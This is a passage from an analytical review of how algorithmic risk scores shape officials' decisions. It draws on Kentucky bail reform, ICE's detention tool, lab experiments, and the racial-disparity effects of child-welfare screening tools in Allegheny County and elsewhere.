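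But the law also required the phone call to include the risk level. If some judges had never asked for it before, part of the 6.2 points came from hearing the label rather than from the recommendation. Albright used the line between low and moderate risk to estimate how large that part could be. Defendants on both sides of that line got the same recommendation, so any growth in the gap there should come only from more judges hearing the label. The gap before the law was 80 percent of the gap after it (7.9 divided by 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using the labels in about 80 percent of cases.

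The old gap of 6.5 points at the high-risk line therefore includes at most 80 percent of the label's full effect, which can't be more than 6.5/0.80, or 8.1 points. The missing fifth is at most 1.6 points, which leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation. That is a rise of roughly 30 to 40 percent in lenient bail for these marginal cases.

This range accounts for greater use of the labels but not for chance variation. The records from before the law cover less than three months, so the 80 percent figure is rough. A simpler check, on defendants who faced only a misdemeanor charge and scored no risk points, is more reassuring. Judges learned little from hearing that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient bail for the group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

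### Less blame for a mistake

Albright's explanation in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) is that a mistaken release does less harm to a judge who followed an official recommendation, because some of the blame may go to the legislature.

The threshold formula shows how this could change a decision. Suppose a judge gives a needless detention a weight of 3 and a mistaken release a weight of 7, and so detains anyone whose risk is above 30 percent. If sharing the blame lowers the 7 to 5, the threshold rises to 3/8, or 37.5 percent. The judge now releases a defendant whose risk they put at 35 percent, though their estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

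Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Albright cites reports of New York judges routinely saying they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The finding that judges followed detention advice more often just before an election also fits.

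The Kentucky data show that recommendations do more than inform judges, but they don't show that blame explains the additional effect. Judges may have felt a duty to do what the legislature asked, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. These explanations have different consequences for policy. If judges were avoiding effort, a state could get much the same result without a risk score by changing which decision requires a reason.

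The law set a much more lenient policy than judges had been following. It recommended waiving money bail in about 90 percent of cases, while judges had been waiving it in only about a third. To match their existing practice, the state would have had to set the cutoff for leniency at 4 points instead of 14. A cutoff of 2 points on the same checklist would have made the recommendations harsher than that practice.

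Judges moved only partway toward waiving money bail, and still required it from more than half of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants after the law. Waiving bail also doesn't add a release when the defendant would have paid anyway, which may help explain why Stevenson found that the same law raised the number of releases only slightly.

### A policy change through a software update

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a risk-prediction aid to carry policy in the opposite direction. Its software recommended whether officers should detain the immigrants they had arrested, release them or refer the case to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release. It also cut referrals by two-thirds, and the software then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

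The Department of Homeland Security said it removed the option to recommend release from ICE's risk assessment tool to fit an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order called for an end to "catch and release". The stated reason was policy, not new evidence that immigrants had become more dangerous or more likely to flee.

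In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions before and after that date and found that releases fell suddenly from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the software now recommended detention far more often. When officers did order a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

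Hausman could not tell how much of this drop came from the missing recommendation, because ICE changed how the software scored flight risk at the same time. Officers may have been reacting partly to higher scores.

*Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) also found that officers started departing from the software's advice in February 2017, soon after President Trump took office and before the software changed. That gradual shift wouldn't explain a sudden drop in June, so the new version probably had an effect of its own. But it reinforced a policy that officers already knew about, and their managers may have told them what the new version was for.

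ICE officers are also less independent than judges. Before the change, they overrode well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of those to detain. Staff who already lean towards detention are likely to accept a harsher tool more readily than a lenient one. Kentucky provides better evidence that recommendations have an effect of their own. The ICE case shows how quietly an agency can use them, since ICE changed its recommendations by editing software, whereas Kentucky passed a law.

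In *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish obtained the ICE algorithm and were the first to publish how it worked. They concluded that political preferences drove its recommendations, which ICE presented as based on flight risk and danger to the public. An outsider who saw only the word "detain" could not have known whether it reflected those preferences or the person's risk.

### When the display changes how people weigh risk

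An estimate can push people towards an action even without a recommendation. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), McLaughlin and Spiess model a decision-maker who treats a high risk estimate as an implicit recommendation. For example, a doctor might take a high estimate as advice to order a test, and expect to suffer for ignoring it if things go wrong. In the model, such people follow the estimate more closely than they should. This result is theoretical, but Green and Chen tested a related idea in their experiment with 2,140 laypeople.

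Green and Chen asked some people to estimate risk and others to make decisions, so that they could separate a change in people's beliefs about risk from a change in how they weigh it. Asking each person to do both would have made everyone think harder about risk, including those who were supposed to decide without the aid.

About half of the participants read profiles of criminal defendants, and the others read profiles of applicants for government home-improvement loans. Within each setting, half saw an algorithm's risk estimate, as a percentage, and half did not. A quarter of each of these groups estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested, or that an applicant would default. The rest decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the applicant.

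Green and Chen used the average risk estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed. They calculated it separately for people with and without the algorithm. If the algorithm changed only beliefs, defendants with the same perceived risk should have been equally likely to be detained whether or not the algorithm was shown.

| Average across cases | Without the algorithm | With the algorithm |
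|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of defendants | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Defendants detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Perceived risk of loan applicants | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loan applicants rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

In the pretrial task, decisions followed perceived risk more closely when participants saw the algorithm. Each extra 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 2.39 with the algorithm and by 1.82 without it. Seeing the algorithm lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 points at a perceived risk of 30 percent and raised it by 8.7 points at 60 percent.

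With the algorithm, participants in Green and Chen's study kept nearly the same threshold for detention but applied it more strictly, which isn't the same as becoming more cautious. Going by the coefficients that Green and Chen report, a typical participant was as likely to detain as to release at a perceived risk of about 46 percent without the algorithm and 45 percent with it. Applying the threshold more strictly could be an improvement if participants' earlier departures from it were careless. It is a change of policy if they had been making exceptions for good reasons, such as the harm that jail would do to a particular defendant, and stopped making them.

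Using average risk estimates to stand in for each decision-maker's beliefs could also have produced some of this result. Without the algorithm, people may have disagreed more about a given defendant's risk, so the average would poorly reflect what any one of them believed, and their decisions would seem only loosely related to risk. Showing everyone the same number would bring their beliefs closer together and make that relationship look stronger, even if nobody gave risk more weight. Green and Chen report that their data rule out alternatives such as participants simply becoming more confident, but a mismatch between individual and average beliefs is hard to exclude because no participant gave both a risk estimate and a decision.

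In the loan task, the algorithm roughly doubled the odds of rejection at any given level of perceived risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30 percent had an 8.7 percent chance of rejection without the algorithm and 18.8 percent with it. The algorithm greatly lowered people's estimates of risk, but they didn't approve more loans.

The 8.3 percent cut in government aid that Green and Chen describe is the difference, in percentage points, between two simulated rejection rates. In their simulations, if the algorithm had changed people's beliefs but not the weight they gave to risk, rejections would have fallen from 22.2 percent without the algorithm to 14.9 percent. With both changes, the rate was 23.2 percent. That is only about 1 point higher than with no algorithm, and in the actual decisions even that difference could have been due to chance.

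Participants may have become more risk-averse, as Green and Chen conclude, or they may never have used percentages to decide. Someone who rejects the weakest-looking fifth of applicants will still reject about a fifth after learning that defaults are rarer than expected. On Green and Chen's measure, that person would look more risk-averse despite following the same rule. Either way, better information about risk didn't lead to more loans, and agencies that expect it to may be wrong.

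It is unclear how far this applies to officials. The participants were online workers who earned about $15 an hour, knew only a few facts about each person and had no responsibility for what happened afterwards. Judges have habits built over thousands of cases, which might protect them from this influence. Green and Chen respond that similar framing effects have influenced judges and financial professionals in other experiments. They also cite a study in which 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence after seeing a risk assessment, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. The Dane County judge's use of cash bail likewise rose for high-risk defendants and fell for low-risk ones. But neither study measured perceived risk, so a change in it could explain both results.

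Asking officials whether an aid has changed their priorities may not reveal whether it has. Green and Chen found that the algorithm made participants pay more attention to risk in both settings, but participants who saw it expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't.

### Reading a threshold from decisions

Decisions may reveal priorities that people can't report. Suppose a court plots the share of defendants its judges detain at each displayed level of risk. Almost everyone below 30 percent goes free and almost everyone above it goes to jail. Rearranging the threshold formula gives the weight that the judges must be putting on each kind of mistake:

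C_miss / C_false = (1 − t) / t

With t at 0.30, this is 0.70/0.30, or 2.3. The judges are acting as if a missed offence were 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention.

| Risk at which judges switch to detention | Weight of a missed offence relative to a needless detention |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.67 |

Judges rarely say how many people they would jail needlessly to prevent one crime. Once a court records a risk percentage for every defendant, anyone with access to the data can estimate that number and object to it, which could be one of the most useful things about a risk-prediction aid. If judges in one courthouse start jailing defendants at an estimated risk of 20 percent and judges in another start at 40, the two courthouses are applying different policies to people with the same estimated risk.

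Real decisions seldom switch so cleanly. In Kentucky before the 2011 law, judges waived money bail for 60 percent of defendants with no points, 18 percent of those with 13 and 16 percent of those with 14. Judges heard only the label, so they couldn't have applied a threshold within the moderate range. And since 40 percent of people with the lowest possible score still had to post money, judges were reacting to something other than the score. The points weren't percentages, so they can't go into the formula. The Kentucky records show that judges were much less lenient than the legislature wanted, but they don't show how either weighed the two mistakes.

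The calculation also assumes that judges believe the score. Two judges might both start detaining people at a displayed risk of 20 percent. The first accepts the estimate, and therefore treats a missed offence as 4 times as bad as a needless detention. The second has read the police reports and thinks the true risk is usually about 10 points higher, so this judge's real threshold is about 30 percent and the ratio is about 2.3. Because their decisions are identical, an analyst who assumed that both believed the score would give both a ratio of 4, and would consider the second judge much harsher than they are.

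*Revealed Information* (2024) tests whether a judge's bail decisions could be a rational response to some information about risk. The analyst has to specify what the judge values and what the judge believed at the outset. The method can then show which combinations of values and initial beliefs fit the decisions. The decisions alone may not single out one combination, and more data on the same decisions wouldn't solve this problem.

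Judges may also have aims that the two costs leave out. Suppose a judge detains older defendants whose risk is above 25 percent but, out of mercy, detains younger ones only above 50 percent. If half of the defendants at every level of risk are young, the plot will show nobody detained below 25 percent, half detained between 25 and 50, and everyone detained above that. An analyst who assumed a single threshold and placed it in the middle would put it at about 37 percent, which this judge never uses. Age is a realistic example, since Virginia's judges did treat young defendants more gently than their scores suggested. Splitting the data by age would reveal both thresholds, but an analyst can split the data only by characteristics that somebody recorded.

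Even a correctly measured threshold might reflect the harm a mistake does to the judge rather than to society. In Albright's model, judges care only about damage to their reputations. A ratio of 2.3 could then mean that a bad headline is 2.3 times as unpleasant for the judge as the criticism that follows a needless detention. A court that wrote the 30 percent threshold into an official table would then be basing its policy on judges' fear of bad press.

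A court could learn more from an experiment that gives judges written cases identical except for a randomly chosen risk estimate, so that differences in the charge or the police report couldn't explain a change in their decisions. It could also ask a separate group of judges how risky they thought each defendant was, as Green and Chen did with laypeople. This would help distinguish a judge who distrusts the estimate from one who fears crime more, though judges might take more risks on paper than in court.

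### What a "high risk" label leaves out

Labels hide the threshold that a percentage might help to reveal. A hypothetical Kentucky defendant with a pending case (7 points), an earlier misdemeanor conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scores 13, so the pretrial officer tells the judge "moderate risk". If the officer couldn't verify that the defendant had a sufficient means of support, the score would rise by 1 point and the label would change to "high risk". After June 2011, the defendant would also lose the recommendation against money bail.

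The data did not require the high-risk label to start at 14. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a US organization critical of these tools, describes such categories as policy decisions, not scientific facts. It gives the example of a defendant with a 20 percent chance of missing court, who might be detained in one place but not in another because officials tolerate different amounts of risk. A judge who hears only "high risk" may not realize that four out of five such defendants would appear in court.

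Albright found a gap between low-risk and moderate-risk defendants whose scores differed by one point, which suggests that the choice of label has consequences. An administrator who moved the cutoff between those labels would probably change the bail of many defendants without changing anyone's estimated risk.

Labels can also hide who makes the policy. Kentucky's legislature attached its recommendation to the words "low" and "moderate", but the state's pretrial agency had built the checklist that assigned those labels. If the agency had later started the high-risk range at 10 points instead of 14, everyone with 10 to 13 points would have lost the recommendation without a vote by the legislature.

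Showing the percentage beside the label, as Montana's table does, lets judges apply their own threshold. But they are still left to assume that the people at highest risk gain most from an intervention.

Choosing participants by predicted risk can miss the people a program would help most, even when the predictions are good. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a study by Black and colleagues of a program for people claiming unemployment insurance. Their model was better than earlier ones at predicting how long people would stay on benefits, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from the program. An agency that used the model to choose participants would have found the people likely to be out of work longest, who were generally not the ones it could help most.

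Risk can still be a reasonable guide, however. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examined five datasets from different fields. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more, although the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. Choosing people by their estimated benefit had mixed success at best, partly because benefits are much harder to estimate than risks. An agency may also have moral reasons to put the people at highest risk first even if others would gain more. That policy is defensible, but an agency that uses a risk score can easily adopt it without anyone giving reasons for it.

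### Triage scores

Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" to account for what an intervention would do. A triage score estimates how likely a defendant is to belong to each of the four groups introduced earlier: safe, preventable, backlash and hopeless. The last two columns of the table describe two invented sets of 100 defendants.

| Group | Rearrested if released without bail? | Rearrested with cash bail? | Set A | Set B |
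|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 60 | 68 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 10 | 25 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 20 | 5 |

An ordinary risk score doesn't distinguish preventable defendants from hopeless ones, so it gives sets A and B the same risk of 30 percent. But cash bail for everyone would leave rearrests in set A at 30, because it would stop 10 people from offending and cause 10 others to offend, perhaps because they lost their jobs while in jail. In set B, rearrests would fall from 30 to 7.

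Suppose each demand for bail does 2 units of harm and each rearrest does 10. Releasing everyone does 300 units of harm in either set. Demanding bail from everyone does 500 in set A (200 from the bail and 300 from the rearrests) and 270 in set B. The court should release the people in set A and demand bail from those in set B, even though everyone in both sets has the same risk score.

In Imai and colleagues' framework, a court that relies on risk scores alone in effect gives no weight to rearrests after cash bail, which makes cash bail look better than it is. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of people arrested in Dane County would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail. This suggests that the error could be large, since most of the people whom a score correctly identified as likely to offend would then offend even with cash bail.

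With triage scores, a court can also compare a decision with what would have happened otherwise. Safe and preventable defendants both avoid rearrest when they get cash bail, so bail seems equally good for both if the court counts only results. But the court might consider bail worse for the safe defendant, who would have avoided rearrest without it.

Nobody can see what the same person would do both with and without bail. Set B might really contain 23 preventable defendants, 7 hopeless ones and no backlash. Rearrests would still be 30 without bail and 7 with it, so no trial could reveal the difference.

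Imai and colleagues deal with this by restricting how a court may count harm. It can add the harm of what happened to the regret over what would have happened, but it can't add anything extra for a particular combination of the two. The totals then depend only on the two rearrest rates, not on the exact mix of groups. As a result, the method can't represent some moral views, such as the belief that turning a law-abiding defendant into an offender is worse than the harms of needless bail and a new crime combined. Imai and colleagues also acknowledge that when there are only two possible decisions, an ordinary loss function can represent the same preferences. In this simplest case, the main advance over a risk score is therefore the estimate of what happens under bail, not the accounting for regret.

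Estimating those two rates requires knowing why judges gave bail to some defendants and not others. Utah was a good place to try because the judges worked from files that the researchers could also obtain, including the officers' written accounts of the arrests. The researchers used the files to find simple rules that would do the least harm under different assumptions. In some cases, the best rule required cash bail from substantially fewer people once the calculation counted court dates that defendants missed despite posting bail.

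Imai and colleagues have not built a triage score for any court, and such a score would be harder to check than a risk score. A court can compare predicted and actual rearrests among the people it releases, but it can never confirm that a stricter decision prevented, or would have prevented, a particular defendant's rearrest. The court would also have to decide how bad a rearrest, a demand for bail and a needless detention each are before it could turn the score into a recommendation.

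The groups also depend on which intervention the court is considering. A defendant who would miss court with or without cash bail is hopeless with respect to bail, but might turn up if someone sent a reminder or arranged a lift. A triage score that compared only bail and release would give the judge no reason to try a reminder or a lift.

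## Do risk estimates in human hands widen or narrow group disparities?

There are three ways a risk-prediction aid can change the gap in how officials treat two groups. The scores may be higher for one group, the aid may be available in more of one group's cases, or officials may respond differently to the same score depending on whom it describes. An audit of the tool examines only the scores, so it would not detect the other two.

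Risk scores can affect groups differently when a larger share of one group has a score. In the Utah trial, some defendants with out-of-state records had no PSA. Suppose a score leads judges to release 10 more of every 100 defendants who have one. If 90 percent of one group have a score but only 60 percent of another do, releases rise by 9 per 100 in the first group and 6 per 100 in the second, even though the judges treat every score alike.

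Judges can widen a gap between groups by responding to a tool's ratings unevenly, even if the tool makes the same errors for each group. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 defendants, 30 would be arrested again if released. The tool rates 40 people in each group as high risk, 20 of whom would be arrested again. The judge releases 12 of the high-risk people in group A but 4 in group B, and detains 4 low-risk people in A and 6 in B. In total, the judge detains 32 people in A and 42 in B, whereas following the tool would have meant detaining 40 in each.

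| Defendants detained per 100 | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the tool | 35 | 38 | 3 |
| Tool alone | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Judge with the tool | 32 | 42 | 10 |

The tool has identical error rates for the two groups, and following it every time would close the gap. Instead, the gap more than triples, because the judge gives the benefit of the doubt mostly to one group.

### Different responses to the same score

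Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, looked for this pattern among 554 online workers. Each worker read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Green and Chen randomly chose some workers to also see an estimate from a tool they had built to resemble those in US courts. The profiles included each defendant's race, which the tool did not use.

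When the tool's estimate was lower than the average estimate made without it, workers who saw it moved about 60 percent of the way towards it for both Black and white defendants. When the tool's estimate was higher, they moved 68 percent of the way for Black defendants and 54 percent for white defendants. The confidence interval for that difference is 2 to 25 percentage points.

Green and Chen describe this as a 25.9 percent stronger influence, but the absolute difference was small. In these cases, the tool raised the workers' estimates by an average of 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 points for white defendants. A difference of 1.3 points would change a decision only for a defendant already very close to the threshold.

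The workers also predicted a higher risk than the tool more often for Black defendants (30 percent of the time) than for white defendants (22 percent), and a lower risk less often (29 percent versus 37 percent). Race did not predict these departures from the tool once Green and Chen accounted for factors such as age, charge and criminal history. The workers were adding risk for prior arrests and convictions, which the tool had already counted and which were more common among the Black defendants. People can therefore widen a racial gap by counting criminal history twice, without reacting to race directly.

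However, these departures don't show that the tool widened the gap. Suppose that, without the tool, people would put a Black defendant's risk 10 points above the tool's estimate and a similar white defendant's risk level with it. If seeing the estimate moves them 60 percent of the way towards it, they end up only 4 points above it for the Black defendant. The gap has shrunk, but a researcher who looked only at departures from the tool would still see bias against the Black defendant. The tool also achieved a similar share of the possible reduction in false alarms for both races. The experiment is good evidence that people can respond unevenly to a score, but weaker evidence that showing them one increases disparities overall. In Green and Chen's later simulations, a change in how people weighed risk increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent.

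Wealth may have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) cites an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) as evidence that risk scores may make incarceration more likely for relatively poor defendants. The experiment gave judges hypothetical cases.

Albright's earlier working paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), used real bail decisions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) summarizes its finding that judges' overrides of the recommendations left a wider racial gap in money bail than before the reform, and a wider one than the recommendations alone would have produced. The invented example above shows the same pattern.

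But Stevenson's study of the same reform found no effect on racial disparities, as Green and Chen note. The two studies' findings may differ partly because judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations. If judges in mostly white counties followed them most, white defendants would gain more statewide, even if each judge treated Black and white defendants with the same score alike. Researchers would then see disparities widen statewide but not within individual courthouses. In Dane County, where the trial compared cases before the same judge, the PSA had no detectable effect on racial fairness.

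### A narrower gap in Allegheny County

The most detailed evidence of narrowing comes from Allegheny County's hotline score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers 79,725 reports made between 2010 and 2019, mainly about neglect. About half involved a Black child. The table shows how much more often the county investigated reports involving Black children than reports involving white children, and how much more often it removed a child from home afterward.

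| Difference in percentage points | Gap before the tool | Change after it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all reports | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Investigation, same score and similar reports | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Investigation, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Removal of a child within three months | 3.7 | −1.9 |

Across all reports, the gap narrowed mainly because the share that workers screened in fell by about 4 percentage points for Black children but by less than 1 point for white children. Among the highest-scoring families, investigation rates rose more for white families than for Black families. The county's default of investigating high-scoring families may have led workers to screen in white families they would previously have screened out.

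Investigators don't see the score, so the tool can affect removals only by changing which families they visit. To check whether something else had narrowed the gap in removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues used a comparison group of abuse reports, all of which state law requires the county to investigate with or without the tool. By this comparison, the tool narrowed the gap by 1.7 points, but the confidence interval runs from a narrowing of 3.5 points to a widening of 0.1.

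The narrower gap doesn't seem to have left more Black children in danger. After the tool was introduced, the share of cases in which workers screened out a report but a child entered foster care within six months fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children and from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white children.

Two of the researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, have a stake in these results because they built the AFST under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and disclose interests in a data analytics consulting company. The county did not commission the analysis, according to a draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024). These ties are a reason to examine the comparison carefully, especially since the county introduced the tool everywhere at once and the researchers could not randomize it.

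An evaluation that the county commissioned was less favorable. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported before the AFST with about 34,000 reported after it. They found that the share of children whom workers screened in was already falling before the tool, and faster for Black children than for white children. The tool largely halted that decline, most noticeably for Black children. If the earlier trend would otherwise have continued, the gap might have narrowed further without the tool.

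Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for such a trend and found no consistent one. Their data go back to 2010, whereas Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince mainly used the 19 months before the tool, so the apparent trend may have been a short-term fluctuation. But the longer study also gives reason for caution, because the gap in investigations fell sharply in the year the tool arrived and then widened again. The narrowing lasted only among high-scoring families, which suggests that the default mattered more than seeing a score.

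The county also changed its rule on home visits when it introduced the AFST. Workers had previously needed to arrange a preliminary visit for families with a child under 7, unless they had already decided to investigate. The county lowered that age to 4 and added other conditions. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the tool's timing was unrelated to any other change in screening. They adjust for the children's ages, but this doesn't remove the effect of a rule that changed for some ages and not others. It isn't clear that the new rule affected Black and white families differently, but the change makes the tool's own contribution less certain.

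The studies' findings also differ on consistency between workers. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 29 workers and found that the racial gaps in their decisions varied less after the tool was introduced, with fewer workers far from the average. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change among 11 workers, though they acknowledge that this was probably too few to detect one.

Even when the gap in investigations narrows, the benefits can be unequal. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if someone reported the child again within two months. After workers began using the tool, they accurately screened in about 24 more children a month, almost all of them white. Accuracy also improved for Black children at first, but the improvement faded. But overall, the evaluation found no large or consistent differences between racial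 groups.

### Did the workers correct the tool?

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of workers using the AFST with the decisions that would have followed from its scores alone, assuming that every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper after the county sent updated data. The revised figures come from the research team's summary, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022).

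| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool, original data | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone, updated data | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Workers with the tool, updated data | 50% | 43% | 7 points |

In both versions, the racial gap in the workers' decisions was less than half of what automatic decisions would have produced. In the original data, workers screened out 22.3 percent of all Black children and 17.6 percent of all white children despite scores of 15 or more. The published counts imply that workers also investigated 13.1 percent of all Black children and 19.5 percent of all white children despite scores below 15.

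The size of the difference depends partly on the cut-off score the researchers chose. They used 15 because the county labeled scores of 15 and above as high risk, and because it gave an investigation rate close to the real one. The rates are no longer close in the updated data. Following the tool at that cut-off would have meant investigating roughly 60 percent of children, compared with about 47 percent under the workers' decisions, so a higher cut-off would make a fairer comparison. Cheng and colleagues found a smaller gap under the workers at every cut-off they tried from 10 to 20, and Stapleton and colleagues report that the main findings held in the new data. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its exact size.

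To find out how the workers had done this, the researchers watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. Many thought the AFST scored families too high when they had long records in public systems, such as earlier reports, criminal cases or publicly funded health care. Black families tend to have more of these records. In one case, a family scored 20 after using public mental health services more than 50 times. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody, so visiting the home would achieve little.

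Most workers said they had just considered each family's circumstances and had not been trying to reduce racial disparities. Five caseworkers did take race into account when they thought biased reporting had made a family look worse. One described a teenager who needed nine root canals. His dentist had not reported the family, and the caseworker believed this was because the boy was white.

The interviews suggest how overrides could have narrowed the gap, but they don't show why workers made the decisions in the data. The researchers interviewed people three years after those decisions and showed them the racial disparity figures before asking for explanations. The workers may also have been wrong about some of the tool's faults. One said a family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance, but according to the county's documentation, receiving benefits lowered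 the score for 45 percent of families.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues' comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the AFST to work without human supervision. They think the useful comparison is with what workers did before they had the tool. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to introduce the tool, but Cheng and colleagues' is more useful for deciding whether to let workers override it or to automate screening to save money.

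The tool could narrow the gap in workers' decisions even though the gap in its own recommendations is wider. Black families have higher scores on average, so a worker who follows the scores more closely will tend to investigate more of them. But before the tool, workers investigated Black families more often than white families with the same score, and following the scores more closely reduces that difference. Workers could have treated families with similar scores more consistently while still discounting high scores that came mainly from old records. Neither study shows that this happened, but the two findings don't contradict each other.

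The randomized trials in child protection also found no widening of disparities. Grimon and Mills found a smaller racial gap among low-scoring children, but their trial included few Black children. Baron and colleagues found no evidence of wider disparities in Northampton County.

### Race and poverty across 121 counties

A tool could narrow racial gaps while directing more intervention at poor families of every race. Eiermann examined this possibility using more than a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states, which adopted risk-prediction aids between 2016 and 2019. Investigators used these aids at a later stage than the AFST, after a case had been screened in, when deciding whether maltreatment had occurred. In all but five of the counties, the software flagged any child whose predicted chance of another confirmed case within a year was above 50 percent. The flag usually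 led a supervisor to review the file.

Eiermann matched investigations from the year after each county adopted its tool with similar ones from the year before. The rate of confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points overall, which is about 4 percent of the national rate of about one in five cases.

| Group | Change in confirmed maltreatment, in percentage points | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
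|---|---|---|
| White children | −0.5 | −1.1 to +0.1 |
| Black children | −0.8 | −1.4 to −0.2 |
| Hispanic children | −1.2 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Highest tenth of predicted risk | +2.1 | +0.7 to +3.5 |

Eiermann concludes that the reductions were concentrated among Black and Hispanic children. The estimates point that way but don't establish that the racial gap narrowed, because the fall for Black children was only 0.3 points larger than the fall for white children, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A result can be statistically significant for one group and not for another even when the two results don't clearly differ.

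The rise at the highest level of risk is clearer in the table, but its connection to poverty is indirect. The companies that make the tools don't release their scores, so Eiermann built a substitute score from factors such as age and past confirmations of maltreatment. Children in the top tenth of that score were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family on public assistance. It is therefore plausible that the tools increased intervention in poor families, but this isn't a direct estimate, because many poor children had lower scores and some high-scoring children weren't poor.

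The results by risk group also don't fit easily with the overall result. If each tenth of the sample counts equally, the ten estimates average to a rise of about 0.3 points, while the main estimate is a fall of 0.8 points. Eiermann matched children separately within each risk group, which may explain the difference but also suggests that the findings depend on how the matching was done. The study also excludes counties that never adopted such a tool, so it is harder to rule out the effects of other changes around the same time.

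After the tools arrived, the rate at which children had maltreatment confirmed again within a year rose by 1.3 percentage points, although Eiermann urges caution about treating the tools as the cause. These records don't show that any extra help the tools directed to at-risk families prevented further harm.

### Why a smaller gap may not be fairer

Child welfare agencies record only the maltreatment that someone noticed and reported. Suppose 20 of every 100 families in each of two neighborhoods, A and B, seriously neglect a child. Teachers, police and clinics watch neighborhood B more closely, so the agency's records show 16 cases per 100 families there and 8 in neighborhood A. A model that predicts those records perfectly will rate families in B as twice as risky, on average.

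Suppose also that workers have been investigating 12 families in each neighborhood. A researcher who compares investigations with recorded risk will conclude that workers have been too lenient in B and too strict in A. If a risk score leads workers to investigate 16 families in B and 8 in A, that apparent disparity disappears. But the two neighborhoods have the same amount of neglect, so using the score has made treatment less fair, with twice as many investigations in B as in A.

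This problem also affects Rittenhouse and colleagues' estimate of how much of the gap in Allegheny County was unwarranted. They compared Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which they inferred from whether a child left at home entered foster care within six months. By this measure, the unwarranted gap fell from 8.8–10.4 percentage points to 6.2–7.2. But if people report Black families more readily, a Black child is more likely to enter foster care than a white child in the same danger. The measure would then exaggerate Black children's risk and make some unwarranted investigations look justified.

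Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that removals can reflect bias, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens. This is a better defense of the fall in the gap than of the gap's measured size, since a constant bias could distort the size without producing the fall.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the racial difference in recorded maltreatment is real. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black, and others that attribute much of the difference to poverty. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that, because nobody knows the true rates of maltreatment, a change in how often workers investigate one group could mean that the disparity in protecting children who need it has either widened or narrowed.

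A gap can also narrow without helping the group that was worse off. If a county investigates 50 of every 100 Black families and raises its rate for white families from 40 to 46, the gap falls from 10 points to 4, but just as many Black families are investigated as before. The extra investigations are an improvement if they protect white children whom workers had overlooked, but if they are needless, they harm white families without helping Black families.

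One proposed remedy is to suppress predictions for groups in which a model is unreliable. This would stop officials from relying on bad estimates but leave them to decide those cases unaided. If Allegheny County had hidden the scores of Black families, for example, its workers might have continued to investigate them more often than white families with the same score. The remedy therefore helps only if officials decide better without the estimate than with it, which depends on their judgment as well as the model's accuracy.

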